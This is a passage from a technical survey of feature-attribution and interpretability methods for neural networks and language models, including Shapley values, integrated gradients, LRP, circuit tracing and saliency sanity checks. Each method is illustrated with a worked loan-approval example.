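| guarantor, income, default | default |
| income, default, guarantor | default |
| guarantor, default, income | default |
| default, income, guarantor | income |
| default, guarantor, income | guarantor |

For the same model and applicant but a different comparison, the values are now 1/6 for income, 1/6 for guarantor and 2/3 for the absence of a default.

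The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set of features S comes before feature i:

φ_i = sum over S of [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy three axioms:

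- Local accuracy: the attributions and a starting value add up to the output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

The proof holds only for a given v, so it doesn't determine which baseline the bank should use. It also doesn't show that integrated gradients are wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x1 because it is the smaller number at every step along the straight line. Shapley values give 1/2 to each because the output rises only after both numbers have changed. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

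### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, defines v(S) as the average output over cases that share the known features, so it doesn't need a single baseline. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average approval rate is 0.375. For applicant (1,1,0), the SHAP values are 0.083 for income, 0.083 for the guarantor and 0.458 for the absence of a default. They add up to 0.625, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 (approval) and the average rate. The SHAP values for the loan score, rather than the decision, are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

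Estimating the average requires another choice when features depend on each other. Suppose the bank also records whether it has an applicant's payslips, which it has for everyone with a steady income and nobody else. The loan model ignores this record. One option is to average over applicants who share the known facts. The payslips then reveal whether income is steady, so payslips and income get about 0.05 each. The other option is to fill in the unknown facts independently. Payslips then get 0, but the program has to run the model on impossible applicants, such as people with payslips and no steady income. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way, then assume independence to make the estimate easier.

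An exact calculation needs up to 2^M combinations of features, so it is practical only when M is small. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by fitting a weighted sum to a sample of combinations, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the solution converges on the Shapley values:

weight = (M − 1) / [(number of combinations of size |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

With ten features, a combination that includes only one of them has 70 times the weight of a combination that includes five. With three features, all partial combinations have equal weight, and the fit for the baseline (0,0,1) gives exactly 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

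Other versions are for particular types of model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) recommends SHAP for groups of decision trees because the earlier method for explaining their individual predictions violates consistency, meaning that a feature can become more important to the model and still get a lower attribution.

### How the baseline changes the answer

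The table gives the attributions for applicant (1,1,0) in the order income, guarantor, default. Gradient times input and integrated gradients use the smooth output F, LRP uses the small network, and the other methods use the decision. LIME halves a sample's weight for each input changed.

| Method | Baseline (0,0,0) | Baseline (0,0,1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000003, 0.000003, 0 | – | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
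| Integrated gradients | 0.497, 0.497, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | typically 20–300 runs and backward passes |
| LRP without constants | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 extra run per feature |
| LIME | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.89 | 1 run per sample |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | up to 2^M runs |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or a text with every token replaced by zeros. Both loan baselines lead to refusal, so the output condition doesn't distinguish them. The no-signal condition favours (0,0,0) if a blank file means no default, but a cautious bank might treat a missing credit record as a bad sign.

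The better baseline depends on what the applicant wants to know. It is (0,0,0) for "Why did you approve me, when you refuse people with nothing in their file?" and (0,0,1) for "Why did you approve me, when you refused my neighbour who defaulted?" If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients give every black pixel an attribution of 0, even if the network recognised the object by its black parts, because they multiply by the difference from the baseline.

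### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is another input, similar to the actual one, for which the model gives a different output. It doesn't divide credit among the features. Instead, it shows a change that would have been enough. To find one, a program searches for an input z that solves

minimise distance(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

If distance is the number of facts that differ, the nearest counterfactual is the one that changes the fewest facts. For applicant (1,1,0), that is (1,1,1). For a refused applicant with none of the three facts, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) are equally near, so the bank could suggest either a steady income or a guarantor.

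An attribution can't replace this advice. For an applicant with a recent default, no income and no guarantor, an attribution relative to the approved applicant (1,1,0) assigns 2/3 of the refusal to the default and 1/6 each to the lack of an income and the lack of a guarantor. But waiting until the default is no longer recent would not get this applicant a loan, because they would still need an income or a guarantor. Each of the nearest counterfactuals removes the recent default and adds an income or a guarantor.

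The distance has to reflect what people can do. Counting changed facts treats finding a guarantor and finding a job as equally difficult, so a bank could instead weight each change by its difficulty. Some changes, such as becoming younger, should be ruled out. A counterfactual also describes only the model, so it may not predict what happens when an applicant acts on it. If the applicant moves to another town to get a job, other facts in the file may change too.

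For images, the nearest input with a different output may be useless as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues mention that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture can make a network classify it as a completely different object. The search therefore must cover only realistic images, which requires a model of what they look like.

Using a counterfactual as the baseline combines the two kinds of explanation. With (1,1,1) as the baseline for applicant (1,1,0), only the default differs, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute the whole difference in output to it. This shows what separates the approval from the nearest refusal, but gives no information about the income or the guarantor.

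### Attribution in large language models

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Gradient methods calculate an attribution for each number, then add up these attributions to get one value per token. A full analysis produces a table with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes recent adaptations of gradient, occlusion, LIME and Shapley methods to language models.

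Many of these methods require a lot of computation when prompts are long. In one set of tasks that Tan and colleagues analysed, the prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. For a prompt of that length, occlusion would need 12,374 additional runs to explain a single output token. Shapley values would need about the same number for each sampled ordering of the tokens. Integrated gradients would need tens or hundreds of runs and backward passes, while gradient times input and LRP would need only one run and one backward pass.

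Current work often uses attribution methods that need less computation. *ABLE* uses gradient times input to compare language models, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per question. The analysis tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) offers gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and uses another language model to describe the resulting table in words. Readers of that description have to trust the second model as well as the attribution.

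Attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token, are available without extra computation, but they are an incomplete attribution because they describe only one part of the calculation. A token with a high attention weight may pass on little information, and later layers may discard or reverse its effect. Achtibat and colleagues add that attention weights are not specific to an output, so they can't show which tokens favoured "approve" over "refuse".

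### LRP for transformers

The original LRP formula assumes fixed weights between units. In a transformer, the attention weights themselves depend on the input, and the network multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input. Achtibat's group designed AttnLRP to handle these steps:

- For a step with one input and one output, all the relevance passes straight through.
- For a product of two quantities, each gets half of the relevance.
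- For softmax, input i gets x_i × (R_i − p_i × R), where x_i is its value, p_i is the corresponding output, R_i is that output's relevance and R is the total relevance of all the outputs.

The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs. Softmax gives equal, non-zero weights to all the tokens even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining relevance to a hidden constant. As in the small loan network, the inputs can therefore receive less than the full relevance.

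AttnLRP takes little more computation than an ordinary backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues reported that its attributions were more faithful than those from gradient times input, integrated gradients and perturbation methods on models such as LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. By 2026 it had become a common choice. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses it to identify which parts of a prompt matter when a language model designs algorithms, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses it on models that process both images and text.

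Researchers still disagree about the rules. Splitting products equally makes the relevances in the 2 × 3 × 4 example depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. also tested an older version, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed. On a language model that classified film reviews, CP-LRP agreed better with occlusion than AttnLRP did, especially when they applied it to the middle and later layers. This result is a reason to doubt the softmax rule, but occlusion is an imperfect standard, since it gives 0 to both facts that support applicant (1,1,0).

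Other work makes LRP easier to apply. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions for transformers left out some layers between the attention steps. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the record of operations that training software keeps automatically, so developers don't have to rewrite the method for every new network design. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also needs one run and one backward pass, but sends the vector that represents the chosen output token backwards through the network.

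### Curvature and averaged tokens

Two other recent methods address saturation and the choice of baseline. Pramanik and Bastian's *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradients change. These can detect effects that a gradient at a single point misses, but they don't always solve saturation. For applicant (1,1,0), the second derivatives of F for income and guarantor are only about 3 in 100,000, so they are almost as uninformative as the gradients. HETA also measures, without using derivatives, how much the model's predictions change when a token is masked.

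Deleting a token from a prompt shortens the text and can make it ungrammatical, so the model may react to those changes instead of the missing information. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but treats its token as unknown. It compares the response's probability given the full prompt with its probability when that position could hold any token. In the sentence "Ben has a recent default", this would mean averaging over words such as "loan" and "promotion" in place of "default", similar to how SHAP averages over other applicants. Computing this by brute force would take one run for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the prompt.

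### Real failures of language models

Tan and colleagues tested whether attribution helps explain mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. They used AttnLRP on small Qwen3 models, which had failed at following instructions, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. For each failure, they needed a wrong token and a better alternative:

1. Four language models each proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong.
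2. People checked the cases where at least two of the models agreed.
3. The researchers looked for a replacement token that would put the answer back on course.
4. They kept the pair only if the wrong token's score was more than 1 point higher than the replacement's.

Only 17.0% of the failures on long tasks with tools and 40.7% of those in mathematics met these conditions. The method could not be applied to the rest because they had no clear pair of tokens to compare. Among the failures that met the conditions, the attributions were informative for some but not for others. The conditions were deliberately strict, and looser ones would include more failures but make the comparisons less certain.

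Even a good attribution may trace an output only part of the way back to the prompt. If the bank's model writes "Ben defaulted recently" before it writes "refuse", the attribution for "refuse" may point to that sentence instead of to Ben's file. The researcher then has to compute an attribution for that sentence too.

Scores for single tokens also don't show which tokens affected the output in combination. Sun gives the example of a model that checks a claim against a piece of evidence, both of which contain the name "Rodney". A high score for each "Rodney" doesn't show that the model matched them. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens, but a prompt of 12,374 tokens has more than 76 million pairs, too many for a person to read.

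## Can the link be traced through the inside of a network?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it wouldn't show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised which word tends to follow such a sentence. To find out, researchers have to trace the steps between the input and the output.

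To trace the link through a network, researchers first need to find parts of it that have a meaning, and then need a way to test what those parts do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) points out that the numbers inside the network, its weights and activations, do not provide an explanation on their own.

### Internal features and sparse dictionaries

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for internal features, which are directions in the network's activations. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each unit. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a program multiplies each unit's activation by its number in the list and adds the results.

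Suppose a layer has two units, and the feature "guarantor" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). On Ana's file the activations are 3 and 4, so the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. On a file without a guarantor the activations are 4 and −3, and the strength is 0. Both units are active on both files, so a person has to combine their activations to see the difference.

The dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder are such directions. They describe what the network represents at one point, but not how it got there. A transcoder instead imitates a calculation. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a component called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's position separately. The transcoder receives the same input as the MLP and predicts its output:

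1. It compares the input with each feature's encoder vector, which gives a strength for that feature.
2. It sets the strength to zero if it is below the feature's threshold, so only a few features stay active.
3. It multiplies each active feature's decoder vector by the feature's strength, and adds up the results to get the predicted output.

Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real outputs and penalizes active features. The result is a surrogate for one part of the network. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

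### Activation patching

A feature can be present without having any effect on the output, so researchers also intervene. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, replace one activation with its value on another input, and let the network finish. The effect on an output feature F is

effect = F(x, with activation h taken from x′) − F(x)

The small loan network from the discussion of layer-wise relevance propagation has two hidden units, h and g, and its output is h − g. For an applicant with only an income, h is 1 and g is 0, so the output is 1 and the network approves the loan. For an applicant with none of the three facts, both units are 0. Patching h from the second applicant into the first changes the output to 0, while patching g changes nothing, so the approval depends on h.

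Patching can also produce states that no real input would. For an applicant with both an income and a guarantor, h is 2 and g is 1. If a tester replaces h with the value 1 from an applicant who has only an income, the output becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the network refuses the loan, although it approves both applicants without the patch. No applicant makes h and g both equal 1, so this refusal does not show how the network treats real people.

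Each patch takes another run of the network. A faster version, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that patching generally doesn't divide a component's activity among the earlier components that produced it. Their method does, but it works on a substitute for the network.

### Building an attribution graph

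The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from a prompt to one output token. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and its edges are the effects between them. To build one, the researchers take these steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
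2. They replace all the model's MLPs with this transcoder to get a replacement model.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at the values they had in the original model.
4. Starting from the output token, they work backwards to calculate how much each feature, input token and error term contributed directly to each later node.
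5. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones into "supernodes".
7. They change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing makes the fourth step possible. With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's effect on another is only a matter of multiplying and adding, so the edge from feature s to feature t is

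A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w is a weight that is constant for this prompt. Suppose "guarantor" has a strength of 2 on Ana's file and a weight of 1.5 towards a feature "acceptable risk", while "no steady income" has a strength of 1 and a weight of −1. The edges are 3 and −1. They add up to 2, which is the strength of "acceptable risk" if this exceeds its threshold. A reader can see exactly which earlier features produced it, and then ask the same question about each of those.

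### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the sentence about Dallas. The graph has two main chains. In one, "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas, which activates features that promote the word "Austin". In the other, "capital" activates features for naming a capital, which also promote "Austin". Some edges run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the graph contains both a two-step calculation and a shortcut.

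The researchers then tested the chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their original strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

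For the most convincing test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from an internal representation of the state. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some required activating the new features more strongly.

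Some of the other agreement between graph and model is less informative because the tests guarantee it. The researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph, and only indirect effects and the final output can contradict it. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero because setting them to zero changed too little, and they suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. However, Lindsey's group fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

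### Pruning and completeness

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, a program measures each node's influence on the output along every path. It ignores the signs of the edges and scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct effects, A² covers paths with two edges, and so on. Suppose the Texas features supply 40% of the input to "Austin" directly, as well as half of the input to another group that supplies the remaining 60%. Their influence is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Since the signs are gone, a feature that opposes the answer counts as much as one that supports it.

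By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues give the results of different limits for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
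| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 4 points, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 12. A graph small enough to take in at a glance therefore leaves out some nodes that matter.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error terms. If errors supply a tenth of the input at every step, completeness is 0.9 for a path of any length, but the replacement score of a three-step path is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

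This is one reason to use cross-layer transcoders. When a model repeats the same information over many layers, separate transcoders need a feature in each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature for all of them. On a sample prompt, the cross-layer version had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the per-layer version, though their completeness scores were similar (0.80 and 0.78). But merging steps can hide real interactions between features. For an analogy ending in "Denmark", the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not.

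The diagrams in the two Anthropic papers are smaller than the pruned graphs because the researchers kept the parts they found interesting and left out routine ones, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. They chose not to measure how complete the diagrams were. A bank given such a diagram for a refused applicant couldn't tell from it how much of the calculation was missing.

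### How closely the replacement matches the model

Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest ones had these properties:

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

For the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so fidelity on ordinary text is probably higher. With the error terms added, the outputs always match, but only because those terms correct whatever the transcoder got wrong.

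Changing both models in the same way is a better test. Ameisen's group suppressed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. This is high enough for the graphs to be useful for suggesting what to test. But after a change, the whole internal states of the two models matched fairly closely only one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), and the match became much worse over the following layers. Long chains in a graph therefore deserve less trust than short ones.

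By their own estimate, Lindsey's group gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they don't show what a typical prompt would yield. In a successful case, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though the tests take more time. That is quick for a researcher but too slow for a bank to examine each of thousands of decisions.

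Training a transcoder beforehand also takes computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI processors. For a transcoder with 5 million features and a model with 9 billion parameters, it would take about 3,844 hours.

### Errors, labels and inactive features

The method can fail entirely on unusual prompts. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretable meaning, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers would particularly want an explanation for prompts like this.

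Labels are another source of mistakes. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Some features estimate the size of the answer, while others work out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. The researchers had mislabelled some of these features when they relied on examples of text. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, including 7 plus 8, but it responds only to adding 6 and 9. They could find these mistakes by checking every feature on all 10,000 possible prompts for sums of two numbers below 100. Few subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes in other graphs may go unnoticed.

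The features may also be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. To compensate, they grouped related features by hand, but different features in a group may be active on different prompts.

The graphs also show only active features. Suppose Ben's guarantor contributes 3 to the feature "acceptable risk" and his recent default contributes −5. The total is −2, so the feature stays off and doesn't appear in the graph, even though its absence is the reason for the refusal. One remedy is to compare Ben's file with a similar file that the model approves, and include in the graph any feature that is active for either file. Lindsey and colleagues used such pairs to find features that represent being unable to answer a question and that switch off when the question names a well-known person.

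### Attention

The frozen attention patterns are probably the largest gap. They preserve the information that moves from one token to another, but the graph can't show why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model chose that word because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

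An attention score depends on two positions, one that may receive information from the other and one that may supply it, so it is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. With about 100 active features at each position, an attention head has about 10,000 pairs for every two tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by these pairs and adds the results to attribution graphs. For Aunt Sally, an informative pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the scores in a similar way and measures how much of each score its features leave unexplained.

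Another approach changes the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that disables most attention connections. On ten graphs from four simple tasks, the modified GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. Calculating a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. The graphs describe the modified model, so a developer who wants to explain the original would have to show that both work the same way. The same applies to weight-sparse transformers.

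Many newer studies still leave attention unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an image generator and treats its attention patterns as constants, because explaining them is a separate and harder problem.

### Replications and open tools

*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the AI company Goodfire, tests the method on how GPT-2 compares numbers, which other researchers had worked out in 2023. Goodfire considers the results a validation of cross-layer transcoders, but also saw hints that the transcoders divide up the calculation differently from the earlier account. The test is useful because its results could be compared with an independent answer, though it covers only one simple mechanism.

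Arora and colleagues, who dispute the need for dictionaries, repeated one of Lindsey's case studies using a model's ordinary neurons and got similar results. Ameisen's group had found that transcoders scored substantially better than neurons on the group's measures of interpretability and completeness, but they also expected graphs of neurons to be useful.

The advantage of cross-layer transcoders may depend on how they are trained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several designs on 100 prompts. The best cross-layer design had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902, while a per-layer design with the same number of active features scored 0.577 and 0.894. This difference is much smaller than on Anthropic's sample prompt.

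Developers no longer need to build the tools themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for models with publicly available weights. It calculates and displays the graphs, and lets users change features to test them. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers the same graphs without any programming. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) reports that the site added interventions in August 2025. Neuronpedia has since added graphs that include attention, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Developers who want to train their own transcoders can use *CLT-Forge* (2026).

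Researchers have used these tools for new kinds of output and input. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces backwards from a probe, a weighted sum of activations that detects a concept, instead of from an output word. With such a probe, the bank could trace what made its model represent an applicant as risky, whether or not the model refused the loan. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies circuit tracing to Gemma 3, a model that processes images and text.

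Interpretation still requires a lot of manual work. In the study of Gemma 3, human experts derived the final circuit from each graph, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that produced all the feature groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that groups and labels features with less human labour, though faster labelling wouldn't recover what the error terms and frozen attention patterns leave out.

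## How can one tell whether a link from output to input is right?

For applicant (1,1,0) and baseline (0,0,0), the methods compared earlier give income attributions ranging from 0 to 0.5, and there is no known correct value to compare them with. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They alter the network or the input and check whether the attribution responds sensibly, build tasks with a known answer, or test whether an attribution helps someone predict what the model will do. Sun distinguishes three qualities measured by such tests: faithfulness, plausibility (whether people find the explanation understandable) and utility (whether it helps them do something). An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others.

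### Randomised weights and labels

Attributions for image networks are usually shown as saliency maps, pictures in which important pixels are bright. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network. A map of outlines can't help a developer find a fault in the network, though it may look convincing.

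Their first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recalculates the map for the same picture. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. In the loan unit, gradient times input gives applicant (1,1,0) attributions of 1, 1 and 0. Replacing the learned weights of 1, 1 and −2 with random weights of −0.3, 0.8 and 1.1 changes the attributions to −0.3, 0.8 and 0, so the method passes. A method that gives 1 to every fact recorded as 1 would return 1, 1 and 0 both times and fail.

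The researchers randomised the layers one at a time, and also cumulatively from the output layer down. In a second test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight whole regions. Guided backpropagation failed. It sets negative gradients to zero at each non-linear step on the way back, and its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

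Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The absolute values of the attributions stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. Someone looking only at a map's brightness could therefore mistake the attributions of a random network for those of a trained one.

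### Objections to the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018) replies to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), by Adebayo's group. The reply shows that the baseline explains much of the similarity for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, the method assigns 0 to all those pixels whatever the network's weights are, just as default got 0 with both sets of loan weights. Two lists that share many zeros have a high rank correlation even if their other values are random.

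When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They did not expect a lower value, because the method multiplies by each pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. With the signs included, the correlation fell to 0. They examined only one method on one dataset, and said they were not claiming to have shown that attributions are trustworthy.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two broader objections. The first is that pure noise gets an excellent score. A method that returned new random numbers each time would produce unrelated maps, so it would appear very sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well in the test.

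The second objection is that a faithful map should stay partly the same when later layers are randomised. If a network's early layers filter out the surface of a lake, later layers receive no information about it, whether their weights are learned or random. The lake should get an attribution near zero in both cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy information past a layer. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the original scores after researchers randomised some of its layers.

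The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the weights, but it is a poor way to rank the others. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses it as a complementary check, but whether one variant of LRP appears to fail there depends on how similarity is measured. After the researchers randomised the last three layers of an image network, that variant's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but scored only 0.45 to 0.56 on another common measure of image similarity.

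### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

In a deletion test, a tester removes inputs in order of attribution, highest first, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. Binder and colleagues ran such a test by replacing patches of an image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods when the weights were randomised, so a developer's choice of method would depend on which kind of test they relied on.

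Deletion tests need a replacement for whatever the tester removes, so they depend on a baseline just as attributions do. The table shows how many removals it takes to turn the approval of applicant (1,1,0) into a refusal:

| Order of removal | Replacements from (0,0,0) | Replacements from (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| income, guarantor, default | 2 | 2 |
| default, income, guarantor | 3 | 1 |

The first order does better with replacements from (0,0,0), and the second does better with replacements from (0,0,1). Shapley values with the same baselines give these orders too, apart from the tie between income and guarantor. So a method can do well in a deletion test because it uses the same baseline as the test.

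Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. A grey square in the middle of a photograph may disrupt the network's processing, so its output can fall even if the covered part was unimportant. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep the images more natural, but blurring only reduces the problem.

Another remedy is retraining, as in ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sarpong and Commey include among the standard evaluation methods. The tester removes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on incomplete inputs, the incomplete test inputs resemble its training data.

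But the attributions describe the original network, not the new one. Suppose the bank again has payslips for exactly the applicants with a steady income, and its model uses only the income record, so an attribution that ranks income highly is right. Once the tester removes income from the data, a new model can learn to use the payslips and be just as accurate. The tester would then wrongly conclude that income had not mattered to the original model.

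### Planted ground truth

A tester can avoid these problems by designing a task in which only one part of the input determines the answer. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this to find out why guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation test. They suspected that the images used in the test had caused the failure. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, in which case one cannot judge the method from their similarity.

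One task used pictures of digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. A correct map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Another task used two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct answer depended only on the photograph that belonged to a fixed group of five classes.

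Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object in the examples, and their maps differed from those for random networks. This is good evidence that the earlier failure depended partly on the choice of pictures. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged correctness by looking at the maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned that judging by eye can mislead.

Planted tests also assume that the network uses the planted information. This is safe to assume if the network is 99% accurate and nothing else in the picture predicts the answer. But the network for paired photographs was right only about 77% of the time, and when it was wrong, nobody knows which object it had relied on. Finding a single large object is also easier than finding several facts that matter only in combination. A method that passes these tests may therefore still fail on an ordinary network with no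 planted information.

### Disagreement between methods

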